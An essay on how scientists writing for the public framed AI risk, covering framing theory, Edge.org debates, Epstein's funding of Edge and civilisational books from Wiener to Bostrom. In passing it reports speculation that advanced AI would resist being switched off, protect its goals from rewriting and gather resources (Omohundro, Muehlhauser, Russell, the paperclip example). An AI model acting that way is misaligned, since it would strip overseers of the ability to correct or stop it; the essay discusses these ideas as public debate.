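# How scientists writing for the public framed the debate about AI risk

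## What framing means, and who counts as a public-facing scientist

Scientists have written about artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers since the 1950s, in books, essays, open letters and, more recently, videos. Many of these works present AI as a turning point for humanity, which may then flourish, lose control of its future or die out. Other people describe the same machines as a source of biased decisions and lost jobs, as a product worth paying for, or as one more tool. They disagree partly about facts, such as how capable the machines will become and how soon. They also disagree about which facts matter, who is responsible and what anyone should do, which communication researchers call differences in framing.

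### What a frame is

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the idea of framing its modern form in 1974, in a book on how people work out what is going on around them. "Frame analysis" was his slogan for examining "the organization of experience", a phrase Persson (2023) quotes in an essay also titled *Frame Analysis*. For example, a bystander who sees a man running down a street may take him for a jogger, a thief or a commuter late for a train. That first reading determines whether the bystander next looks at the man's shoes, the bag under his arm or the station clock. People mostly interpret situations this way without deciding to, and they could not get through a day without doing so.

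Researchers who study news and politics took up a more deliberate version of the idea. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that people who frame something pick out certain parts of what they perceive and make those parts "more salient", meaning easier to notice, understand and remember. He listed four things a frame can do: define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. American reporters did all four when they covered foreign affairs during the cold war. They identified certain civil wars as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and presented American support for the other side as the solution. A text may do only one or two of these things.

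Entman's best evidence that presentation matters is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told people that a disease would kill 600 and offered two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72% chose the certain option. Other people read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, and only 22% chose it.

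Suppose an AI company announces that its new model can write and test software for a whole day without supervision. Here are three ways to present the news.

| | Extinction warning | Labour issue | Product launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Machines are gaining abilities that people may be unable to control | Programmers may lose work, and beginners their way into the trade | Software takes too long and costs too much |
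| Cause | Companies racing one another | Employers cutting their wage bills | A shortage of skilled programmers |
| Judgement | Reckless, because everyone's life is at stake | Unfair, because owners gain what staff lose | Admirable, because a bottleneck is gone |
| Remedy | Slow down until someone can show that control works | Bargaining rights, retraining, a share of the gains | Buy it |

Every sentence in the three accounts could be true, but the accounts differ in what they omit. In Entman's view, omissions can guide an audience as much as what is included. The launch account leaves out anyone who loses, and the extinction warning leaves out payroll. The frame in the third column is easy to overlook, because people tend to notice frames only when somebody is upset.

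Unlike Kahneman and Tversky's options in the disease experiment, which were logically identical, the three AI accounts contain different information. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, reasonably object to using "framing" for both cases, because the broad sense covers most of persuasion and no longer explains anything in particular. The broad sense is still the usual one in discussions of AI, but somebody who changes their mind after reading an extinction warning may be responding to a new argument, and the disease experiment is little evidence about that. Finding a frame in a text also doesn't prove that it influenced anyone, since readers bring their own frames, as Entman stressed, and sometimes keep them.

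### Agenda-setting, narrative and hype

Framing is closely related to agenda-setting, the effect that media coverage has on which issues people consider important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about" (quoted in *Agenda Setting Theory*). For Scheufele and Tewksbury, agenda-setting affects whether we think about an issue, and framing affects how we think about it. A newspaper that runs forty articles on AI in a month makes AI easier to call to mind, almost regardless of what the articles contain. A frame links AI to something else, such as extinction or wages, so that readers judge AI by what they think of that other subject. Maxwell McCombs, who helped to found agenda-setting research, doesn't accept this division. He regards framing as a refinement of agenda-setting, in which the media raise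 the prominence of one aspect of an issue instead of the whole issue. The distinction is still useful for AI, because the complaint that talk of extinction crowds out talk of present harms is mainly a claim about agenda-setting, and it could be true even if the extinction frame persuaded nobody.

A narrative has characters, a sequence of events and an ending. A frame needs none of these and can be expressed in a single phrase, such as "killer robots". In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) treat frames as the building blocks of narratives, which form and fade amid debates over frames. The account of AI as a single decisive moment in human history is a civilisational narrative in this sense, built partly from the extinction frame.

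Hype is exaggeration, so a reader can check it against what a machine does. An alarming frame may contain much more of it than a sober one. But calling something hype is also a way of framing it. Anthis and colleagues note that a speaker who wants to dismiss talk of powerful AI can call it a Silicon Valley marketing ploy, and that the charge resonates after scandals such as Theranos, the blood-testing company that exaggerated what its technology could do. The charge includes all four of Entman's functions: the problem is inflated claims, the cause is firms eager for money, the judgement is dishonesty and the remedy is to stop listening.

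### Framing contests over AI

A framing contest occurs when groups publicly promote different frames for the same issue. Charlotte Ryan coined the term in work on political activism, and Sarah Kaplan developed the best-known model, which describes contests within a single organisation. In her model, people put forward frames that appeal to some of their colleagues, then attack and defend both the frames and one another's standing to speak. Eventually the organisation settles on one frame or postpones the decision. A society has no meeting where it can settle on a frame, so a contest over AI can run for decades.

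Anthis and colleagues looked for such contests in 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, and in 1,391,195 posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. Their software turned each word into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to words used in similar ways, and then searched for clusters, which the researchers labelled by hand. The words nearest to the Twitter cluster they labelled "Existential Risk" were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". They also discussed such topics in 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Thirteen people took part in both rounds.

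Three debates emerged from this material. The debate over method contrasts top-down systems, whose rules experts write, with bottom-up systems, which learn from huge amounts of data. Enthusiasts connect bottom-up learning with rapid progress, and opponents connect it with bias and possibly existential risk. The debate over mind is about whether AI is a tool or something closer to a coworker. One interviewee called a chatbot "an early proto-entity", while another thought the coworker talk was "more a marketing ploy". The debate over morality is largely about whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Interviewees who engaged with it tended to stress only the benefits or only the dangers, and one said they stop listening entirely when they hear words like "catastrophic".

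Someone who warns of extinction usually takes a side in all three debates, claiming that abilities emerge that nobody planned, that the system behaves more like an agent than a tool, and that development should therefore slow down. Listeners have to accept a lot at once, and one who thinks of AI as a tool may never consider the case for slowing down.

Anthis recruited English-speaking professionals from LinkedIn events and coded the interview transcripts alone, so the three debates may fit people in the industry better than the general public. The study also did not measure whether any frame changed what people built. People who pass on a warning can make it seem more or less serious, which risk researchers call social amplification, and they can also leave out part of it. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may reach an investor as "superintelligence is coming". In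 a suggestive case cited by Anthis and colleagues, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of slowing AI down, with a critical part in the decision to start the company. If Altman's account is right, OpenAI's founders took up Yudkowsky's definition of the problem without his remedy.

### Existential risk, superintelligence and the control problem

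In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. A world war with conventional weapons would be global but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

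The second half of that definition extends existential risk beyond extinction, so somebody has to decide what humanity's potential is. Bostrom's examples of existential disaster included a future in which human life carries on but never develops into what he called posthumanity. Many readers would not consider that a disaster. The later paper *Existential Risk* changed the phrase to potential for "desirable future development", which at least makes the value judgement explicit. A danger can also count even if it turns out not to have been real. Bostrom included the first atomic explosion because some people at the time feared it might ignite the atmosphere, though physicists now know that it could not have.

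Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task, so a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a *New York Times* bestseller according to Wikipedia's *Nick Bostrom*, did much to popularize the word. The control problem is how to ensure that such a system does what people want, and that they can still correct it if it does not. In 2002 Bostrom gave the example of a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The cause is a badly chosen goal and the power to pursue it, not malice. Bostrom then placed the danger only fourth in a rough ranking of sudden ways humanity could end, below the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer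 simulation that somebody switches off.

### Visible scientists

Rae Goodell, a communication researcher, studied the scientists most visible to the public in her Stanford doctoral thesis and then in a 1977 book, *The Visible Scientists*. In August 1972 a panel of 24 people, mostly science reporters, named the scientists they judged most visible. Physics Today's *Standing in the limelight* (1975) printed the list of 39, with the biologists Barry Commoner (19 mentions) and Paul Ehrlich (14) at the top. In the 1950s scientists who wanted influence had mostly advised the government privately. By the late 1960s many had concluded that private advice achieved little, and they turned to the press, the courts and political campaigns.

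Goodell's visible scientists were relevant, controversial, articulate, colourful and reputable as scientists. They talked more about policy than science, and they spoke "from personal conscience, not group consensus". Colleagues could ostracise them for it, complaining that they had abandoned the laboratory, strayed outside their fields and bypassed peer review. Goodell thought, as Kirkus Reviews noted, that outspoken scientists did more good than harm, but wanted them to make clear each time whether they spoke as authorities or as concerned citizens.

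Visibility of this kind is rare. *They never appear on TV* (Rödder, Guenther and Joubert, 2025) reports a February 2023 survey that asked 1,000 people in Germany and 1,000 in South Africa to name up to three visible living scientists in their own country. More than half in each country named nobody, even though the pandemic had put virologists on television for two years.

Many of Goodell's visible scientists depended on reporters to reach the public. A public-facing scientist, by contrast, is someone whose claim to attention rests on research and who addresses general readers in their own name, without a journalist or peer reviewer in between. A public-facing scientist network is a standing group that gives such people a place to do this, like the literary agent John Brockman's website Edge.

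A science journalist, by contrast, reports other people's work and chooses whom to quote. Goodell's *Sound Science for the Masses* cites the British writer Maurice Goldsmith's complaint that journalists' accounts of science tend to be negative and scientists' own accounts defensively optimistic. AI doesn't fit that pattern, because scientists have often raised the alarm themselves. A campaigner starts with a desired outcome and gathers support for it. Campaigners and scientists often need each other, as Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel described in their 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*. Bo Lundberg and others had denounced the supersonic airliner for years to little effect, until the environmental movement of the late 1960s adopted it as a symbol and found the case against it already documented. A company spokesperson speaks for an employer with a financial stake in the audience's reaction,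 which is hard to reconcile with Goodell's "personal conscience".

### Four hard cases

Stephen Hawking had all of Goodell's traits, but AI was outside his field. His reputation came from work on black holes and the early universe, so his warnings about AI carried out-of-field authority, the weight people give to a scientist's word on a subject other than the one they are known for. On a five-point scale, Rödder and colleagues' German respondents leaned against visible scientists commenting outside their expertise (2.56), while their South African respondents were near the middle (3.12).

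Whether Bostrom counts depends on how "scientist" is defined. The same survey gave respondents a broad definition that included people who study economics or history, and Goodell's list included the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the linguist Noam Chomsky. By these standards, a philosopher who publishes research on the subject of his warning also counts. But Bostrom mostly offers argument rather than measurement, and readers should treat it that way.

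Yudkowsky is harder to classify. He helped to found a research institute, has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades and reaches readers directly. But he has no academic post and few of the usual marks of scientific reputation, so he may count as a scientist only if the test is the research itself. For most of his public work, "campaigner" is the more informative label, because he writes to halt the development of superintelligence.

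A laboratory's chief executive may have excellent scientific credentials. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Nichols, in *The public perception of science* (1977), observed that none of the scientists Goodell chose to portray worked in industry, although Goodell's longer list of 39 included Edwin Land, who ran Polaroid. But a reader cannot tell whether a chief executive's warning comes from conscience or from the company's interest, and it may well come from both. On AI, such a person is primarily a company spokesperson.

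Audiences do not sort people this carefully. When Rödder and colleagues asked people to name living scientists, 82 Germans named Karl Lauterbach, then the health minister, who does hold academic degrees, and 14 South Africans named Elon Musk.

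## Edge and the idea of scientists writing without intermediaries

In a 1959 Cambridge lecture, the British physicist and novelist C. P. Snow complained that educated people had split into two cultures, literary intellectuals and scientists, who could barely talk to each other. When he asked literary people to describe the second law of thermodynamics, which he considered about as basic as having read a work of Shakespeare's, they responded coldly. Snow later hoped for a third culture in which the two sides would be on speaking terms again. The literary agent John Brockman borrowed the phrase for his 1995 book *The Third Culture*, but used it to describe scientists who write for the public and who, in his view, were "taking the place of the traditional intellectual" without waiting for the literary side to catch up. His contributors included the biologist Richard Dawkins, the psychologist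 Steven Pinker and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

The scheme did have an intermediary, Brockman. He had promoted underground films in 1960s New York before becoming the leading agent for science authors, and according to BuzzFeed News he was known for negotiating big advances.

Brockman's network grew out of a failed art project. In 1971 the artist James Lee Byars planned to lock the hundred most brilliant people he could find in a room and have them ask one another the questions they were asking themselves. A decade later Brockman started the Reality Club, whose members were to question one another in the same way. They met in restaurants, artists' lofts, museums and university boardrooms from 1981 to 1996, according to a press release in Epstein Exposed, an online archive of files about Jeffrey Epstein, who later became one of Brockman's donors. The club moved to a website, Edge.org, in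 1997. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Brockman recalled discussing AI with the writers Pamela McCorduck and Isaac Asimov at the club's first meetings, which he dated to 1980.

### From address book to bookshop

Brockman drew the contributors to Edge projects from people he knew. By 2019 the website listed more than 900 of them, about 80% men, including authors he represented and other well-known people. Some of them met at private dinners. The grandest, the "billionaires' dinner", took place during the TED conference in California, where scientists sat with the founders of technology companies. From 1998 to 2018 Brockman also sent the group one question a year, and they answered in short essays that he posted on the website. Newspapers reprinted some of the essays, and in most years a publisher released the collection as a book. For longer pieces, he posted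 one person's argument and invited the others to reply.

Contributors did much of the publicity themselves. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who answered the 2015 question, also wrote about it in her newspaper column, where she disclosed that Brockman was her agent.

| | Who selects the speakers | Who checks the content | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | Brockman | No referees; other contributors may reply afterwards | Book publishers and donors |
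| Learned society | Existing members, by election | Committees and outside reviewers, for official reports | Members, governments, endowments |
| Scientific journal | Editors, from whatever authors submit | Referees, before publication | Libraries, or the authors' funders |
| Campaign group | Staff, looking for people who share the goal | Staff | Donors |

Edge could publish a philosopher, a roboticist and a novelist on the same subject within weeks, which a journal could not do and a campaign group might not want to do. But a journal's referee can send a paper back if its author has misunderstood the argument it criticizes. On Edge, such a mistake could only be corrected publicly after publication, sometimes on another website.

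### Lanier's myth

In November 2014 Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, visited Brockman in San Francisco. He had been reading news reports of Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings about AI, and he talked about them for an hour without interruption. Brockman published the talk.

Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, objected to the story that AI programs are steps towards a new form of life that will surpass us, but not to the algorithms themselves. He had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its work on recognising faces, and he called that field wonderful. One result of the story, he said, is the "AI winter", when investors lose patience with researchers who promised too much, and careers end. Another is that people defer to programs that seem intelligent. Netflix's recommendations, for example, distracted customers from how few films it had. Once most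 people choose from what a program has already recommended, he argued, nobody can tell whether the program is measuring their tastes or manipulating them.

Lanier took automatic translation most seriously. The programs of the time matched phrases against huge numbers of examples by human translators. Because slang and news change daily, the companies had to keep collecting new examples, but they didn't pay the translators. If customers think of the program as an intelligent being, they have no reason to ask whose work it relies on.

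Lanier therefore compared these ideas to religion. The singularity, the moment when machines are supposed to overtake us, resembles an end of days, and superintelligence resembles a god whom people should hold in terrified awe. He added that people who worked for a god often enriched a priesthood, much as translators who "help the AI" enrich whoever owns the computers. He concluded that the problem was the mythology rather than the algorithms.

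He dealt with extinction in a thought experiment about cheap, 3-D-printed drones that kill people. Terrorists, bored teenagers or a program might direct them. He argued that the danger comes from the drones in each case, so society should work out how to control them, and that worrying about the program is "a massive misdirection".

Lanier's comparison may explain why some people believe in superintelligence on thin evidence, but it can't show that they are wrong. A doctor's prognosis can sound like a prophecy and still be right. His complaint about the translators holds whether or not superintelligence is possible. The drone argument is the weakest part, because it assumes that the damage a weapon does depends little on the intelligence of whoever controls it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found, compares this to saying that humans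 rule the planet because of their hands, in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"*.

Lanier had been making a similar case on Edge since 2000, when he published "One Half a Manifesto" there. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a prominent believer in the singularity, objected in "One Half of an Argument" that AI can never satisfy such critics, because people stop calling something AI once a program can do it.

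### Replies and rebuttals

Eighteen people responded to Lanier in 2014. The physicist Lee Smolin wrote that the people worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Pinker thought they "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that being clever is not the same as wanting something, and that despots want power because of how natural selection shaped humans. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, could not see what an AI would gain by making itself impossible to alter. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought about the issue on a timescale of centuries. McCorduck sided with Bostrom and called the perils just as real as the benefits.

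Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, suspected that several of them had not read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He told Smolin that the argument did not depend on Moore's law. He and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the most-cited AI researchers did, whose median survey answers were a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. He agreed with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate, but argued that a machine built only to calculate digits of pi could, like the one in Bostrom's 2002 example, wipe people out without any lust for power. He answered Kelly's puzzle by pointing out that a machine that lets people rewrite its goals is less likely to achieve its current ones. Kelly had also said that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted, and Muehlhauser replied with the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that its own automated software nearly bankrupted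 before anyone could react.

MIRI had a stronger case than Smolin and Pinker, who were attacking arguments Bostrom had not made. But the pi example depends on a machine that pursues one goal without limit, and a critic could reasonably ask why anybody would build one. Muehlhauser raised this objection himself, then referred readers to chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* for the answer.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied after the others. He opened with the physicists who dismissed atomic energy shortly before it arrived, and complained that many contributors had answered only the bad arguments. He was concerned about a machine that makes excellent decisions while pursuing a goal that does not quite match what people value. His remedy, mild by later standards, was for researchers to aim for intelligence that demonstrably serves human values instead of pure intelligence.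 He thought regulating basic research was infeasible and misdirected.

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, cited the arguments in the Edge exchange as "broadly representative" of the case against treating AI risk as important, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*.

### The 2015 question

Two months after Lanier's talk, Brockman asked his contributors, "What do you think about machines that think?" He began the prompt with Bostrom's superintelligence, "existential risks", the astronomer Martin Rees's book *Our Final Hour* and Hawking's statement that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He then asked whether AIs might expect civil rights, or what kind of government they would choose for us.

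Reports of the number of contributors differ because some count essays and others count people, and because the page grew after it went up. Gizmodo's *Edge Asks The Intellects* reported 182 responses, an early count from the website in mid-January, but then linked to "all 186 responses". Edge settled on 186, although its list of names has 187 entries. Four of the entries are joint, which brings the number of people to 192, the same figure The Marginalian (2015) gives for the book. "Nearly 200" is therefore a fair description of the number of people.

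Omohundro (2015) noted in *Edge Essay* that the contributors did not see one another's answers before submitting, so the range of opinion does not come from people reacting to each other. Rob Bensinger compiled a digest for MIRI with extracts from all 32 argumentative essays by computer scientists and software engineers. About six of the writers treat machines escaping human control as a serious danger. Steve Omohundro expected most advanced systems to resist being switched off and to gather money and computing power, because both help with almost any goal. Thomas Dietterich described four steps to an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design ever better machines. He considered only the fourth step dangerous, in which a system gives its creations resources and autonomy, and he thought engineers could easily limit the resources. The others are Russell, Yudkowsky, the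 roboticist Joshua Bongard and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

About ten played down the danger. Brooks wrote that fears of runaway AI "are not even remotely well grounded", and compared them to seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting warp drives. Roger Schank, who had worked on AI for decades, wrote that "there is nothing we can produce that anyone should be frightened of". Peter Norvig of Google doubted that intelligence is a superpower. He had thought about the Middle East for an hour without finding a solution, and was fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster would not have found one either. The founders of DeepMind, including Demis Hassabis, remarked on the "doomsday images" in the media and wrote that the reality was "not so extreme".

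The other sixteen mostly wrote about other topics. Ross Anderson, a security researcher, worried about privacy because software could infer a person's sexual orientation from about four Facebook "likes". Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan pointed out that even the people who build such systems don't understand how they reach decisions. They wrote that we may eventually have to worry about all-powerful machines, but should first worry about giving machines decisions they are not intelligent enough to make. Bruce Schneier asked how a court could punish a machine that steals.

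Another reader of the extracts would put an essay or two in a different group. Daniel Hillis, for instance, expected thinking machines to be "hungry for power", but compared them to corporations and governments, which people have so far survived. But the affiliations are not in doubt. Of the six who warned of losing control, Omohundro, Russell and Tallinn were advisers to MIRI, and Yudkowsky worked there. That may only mean that worried people join such organisations. Still, in early 2015 few of Edge's computer scientists defended the extinction frame, apart from those connected to this one small institute.

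Someone who read only the press coverage would not have guessed this. The Spanish newspaper *El Mundo* introduced its selection with Hawking's warning and asked whether we should fear an out-of-control army of humanoids. Sheizaf Rafaeli, an Israeli computer scientist, wrote in his essay that the arrival of thinking machines would probably be less traumatic than some people feared, but his newspaper column about the question was headlined "Is Your Computer About To Become The Enemy?" The publisher's description of *What to Think About Machines That Think*, reproduced on Perlego, also starts with Hawking. In MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), Bensinger regretted that most people had probably learned from the coverage only that "Stephen Hawking thinks AI is scary!", and not why.

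### Possible Minds

Brockman returned to the subject in 2019 with *Possible Minds*, a collection of 25 essays built around the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warnings about machines that learn and make decisions. The table of contents, which the Czech book database Obálky knih reproduces, summarizes each essay. Russell foresees superintelligent machines whose objectives conflict with ours and whose drive to preserve themselves may be impossible to overcome. The philosopher Daniel Dennett says in effect that nobody should build such machines: "We don't need artificial conscious agents. We need intelligent tools." George Dyson, a historian of technology, doubts that anyone could understand a machine complicated enough to behave intelligently.

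In his chapter, Pinker treats Wiener's book as an early example of "tech prophecy", by which he means grim warnings, like those of the Old Testament prophets, that people will pay dearly for their decadence. Lanier's comparison with religion is similar, but Lanier wanted to know who gets paid, while Pinker is describing a type of writing.

Brockman presented the disagreement as the book's attraction. At the San Francisco launch, recorded as Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2019), he interviewed Brooks, Gopnik and Russell on stage. One blurb uses what seems to have been the book's working title, *Deep Thinking*. It lists Russell, Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark as deeply concerned, and Brooks, Dennett and Pinker as holding "a very different view". It calls the collision of their views "salutary and exhilarating".

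### Did Edge promote the extinction frame?

Edge arguably steered its contributors toward the risks of superintelligence. Brockman put Bostrom, Rees and Hawking at the top of the 2015 prompt, so anyone who wanted to write about privacy or wages had to change the subject. In his own answer, Bostrom called for more research on controlling superintelligence and said the field should recruit "top minds" now. Someone who saw only the prompt and the publisher's description could easily conclude that Edge was warning the public about AI.

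Brockman was probably not promoting the extinction frame, since he started with Lanier, who opposed it. Brooks and Pinker, two of its firmest opponents, took part in all three projects, as did Russell, and among the computer scientists who contributed in 2015, sceptics outnumbered those who were alarmed. A later German review, which Edge quotes on its press page, found the essays equally pessimistic and optimistic. Brockman seems to have had no great interest in which frame prevailed. As a literary agent, he had some reason to prefer a continuing debate to a settled one, because it could supply material for another book.

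Edge did promote the topic. In the terms of agenda-setting research, Brockman helped to make AI extinction a subject educated readers thought about, while leaving them free to dismiss it. The format still slightly favoured the extinction frame, because a debate over whether machines will destroy us keeps that possibility in view even when most speakers say no. It also favoured people Brockman already knew. Lanier spoke up for translators, but Brockman's list of respondents to him included none.

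### Jeffrey Epstein's money

Edge's largest donor by far was Jeffrey Epstein, a financier convicted in 2008 of soliciting minors for prostitution, who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. BuzzFeed News examined the Edge Foundation's tax filings for 2001 to 2017 and found that foundations associated with Epstein had given $638,000 of almost $857,000 in donations, or about three-quarters. The filings record no gifts from him between 2006 and 2008, but at least $50,000 a year from 2009 to 2011, after his conviction. His last gift, $30,000, came in 2015. The last billionaires' dinner took place in March of that year.

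The filings also give some idea of how Edge spent its money. Book contracts brought in about $1.48 million, and the website and other running costs came to about $1.27 million. That left roughly $210,000 towards the $706,000 that Edge spent on travel, conferences and meetings, so donors had to cover about $500,000. Pooled money can't be traced to particular expenses, but on these figures book income could have covered the cost of the annual essays, while the dinners and gatherings depended on Epstein. He also funded the foundation's only major grant, a $100,000 prize for the physicist David Deutsch, who later wrote for *Possible Minds*. Deutsch told BuzzFeed News that the sponsor's name had meant nothing to him.

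In return Epstein got introductions. He attended the billionaires' dinner in 2011, as did Jeff Bezos, Sergey Brin and Musk. Byline Times (2025) reports that his name was visible on an Edge email list that December, alongside the names of Silicon Valley founders. A press release from about 2012, *World's Most Prestigious Think Tank Gets Backing*, calls him a "science philanthropist and Edge member". Evgeny Morozov, a writer and former client of Brockman's, made some of the connection public in *Jeffrey Epstein's Intellectual Enabler* (2019). He has published emails from 2013 in which Brockman tried to arrange for him to meet Epstein.

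None of these accounts contains evidence that Epstein shaped what Edge published about AI. He is not among the eighteen people who answered Lanier or the 192 who answered the 2015 question, and his recorded donations stopped four years before *Possible Minds*. Contributors with documented ties to him were not presenting AI as an extinction risk either. According to Scientific American's *Why did Jeffrey Epstein cultivate famous scientists?*, he gave $225,000 to Seth Lloyd, an MIT engineering professor whose 2015 essay called deep learning "conceptually shallow". Pinker, who flew on Epstein's plane in 2002 at Brockman's request and says he disliked Epstein immediately, was a sceptic throughout. Epstein Exposed shows that the *Deep Thinking* blurb comes from documents that a congressional committee released. This suggests that Epstein had a copy of the text, but not that he had any say in it.

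The Nerve argues that billionaires and Edge's thinkers converged over decades on a "master philosophy" of domination. Ahmed (2025) contends in *How Epstein Channelled Race Science and 'Climate Culling'* that ideas about racial hierarchy and genetic "optimisation" circulated in the same technology circles. Even if Ahmed is right, those ideas concern heredity and population, and they don't show whether a machine could escape control. Edge's contributors did not converge on AI, since they were still contradicting one another in print in 2019.

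A weaker influence is harder to rule out. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes has pointed to broad evidence that funders' interests often affect research, and Epstein's money helped determine who met whom. In January 2026 Scientific American reported that most of an estimated 5.2 million records had not yet been released, so later releases could change this assessment. Some contributors objected to Epstein's involvement without evidence that it had affected content. In July 2019 the science writer Carl Zimmer told Edge to remove his profile and essays because he didn't want to give Epstein "any tacit approval".

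## AI as a story about the human species, told in books from 1950 to 2025

*Life 3.0*, by the physicist Tegmark (2017), joined a line of works, going back to 1950, that treat AI as an episode in the history of the human species.

A civilisational story about AI has four features. Its subject is humanity as a whole rather than a single profession or country. It runs on a historical or cosmic timescale, so the next few decades appear alongside the origin of life or the first farms. It has a single turning point, usually the arrival of machines that think better than people do. And its readers belong to the generation that decides how it ends. This list is a way to compare the books, not one their authors worked from, and several of the books fit it only loosely. A story that has all four features could still be true.

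### Wiener, Good and Vinge

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician whose warnings later gave Brockman the theme of *Possible Minds*, wrote *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) to bring the ideas in his technical book on control and communication in animals and machines to general readers. He was mostly afraid of what people would do to one another with automatic machinery, but he also pointed out that a machine able to learn might not make the decisions its owners would have made or would accept. "The choice of good and evil knocks at our door," he wrote. Ten years later, writing for scientists in the journal *Science*, he argued that machines might act too fast for anyone to intervene, so their makers should be sure in advance that they had chosen the right purpose. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose program had learned to play draughts, replied in the same journal that machines have no will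 and produce only what people have put into them.

In a 1965 paper for computer specialists, the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this one could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace the idea of an intelligence explosion to this paper. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building one soon. In 1998 he wrote that he suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

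Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, told a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" in the 1950s for a point at which technical progress becomes too fast to understand, but Burden and colleagues credit Vinge's essay with spreading it. Vinge thought that if nobody could prevent or confine the singularity, one possible result was the "physical extinction of the human race".

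### The same story with a happy ending

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, cheerfully expected machines to replace biological humans. In *Mind Children* (1988), which Harvard University Press published for general readers, he described robots as our descendants, who would inherit the Earth. People who wanted to join them could have their minds copied. He imagined a robot surgeon that works through a patient's brain, replacing each layer with a computer simulation, until the patient wakes up in a machine.

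Ray Kurzweil told the story to a much larger audience. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a *New York Times* bestseller, covers six epochs, from the physics of the early universe to the last, when intelligence spreads through space and the universe "wakes up". He expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years' worth of progress, and dated the singularity to 2045. The book includes humanity, the cosmic timescale and the turning point, but the fourth feature is weak because Kurzweil thought the outcome nearly inevitable. Readers mainly had to live until the singularity, and he had already co-written a health guide to help them, subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*.

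The civilisational story does not depend on fear, but a writer who accepts the whole plot from Moravec or Kurzweil can turn it into a warning by changing the ending, as Bill Joy did. Joy, the chief scientist and a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998. He read part of Kurzweil's next book before publication and found the predictions believable and the prospect dreadful. "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published for technology enthusiasts in April 2000, argued that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines posed a danger that nuclear weapons did not, because they could copy themselves and a small group could make them without rare materials or huge factories. Joy's remedy was to give up some kinds of research altogether. In Entman's terms, he and Kurzweil agreed on what was coming but disagreed about the judgement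 and the remedy.

Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100 in *Our Final Century* (2003), but AI had only a small part in that estimate, and he worried more about engineered diseases. He placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take the faithful to heaven. Burden and colleagues, writing in a volume that Rees co-edited, consider his scepticism "perfectly reasonable" and argue that the speculation of those years lacked both a formal framework and supporting observations.

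Nick Bostrom set out to provide the framework in *Superintelligence* (2014). The book opens with a fable in which some sparrows decide that an owl could build their nests and guard their young. Most of them fly off to look for an owl egg before any of them has worked out how to tame an owl, and Bostrom leaves the ending open. The rest of the book is much drier and gives the full version of the argument that Muehlhauser later used against Edge's sceptics. Bostrom replaces the calculating device from his 2002 paper with a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible, which turns the whole Earth into a factory. Telling it to make exactly a million might not help, because it could never be certain of its count and might use the planet to keep checking.

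Burden and colleagues point out that this reasoning assumes a machine that always acts to maximise some quantity. Humans have general intelligence and evidently do not act this way, and it is unclear whether a superintelligence would. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book anyway, and it became a bestseller despite coming from an academic press.

### *Life 3.0*

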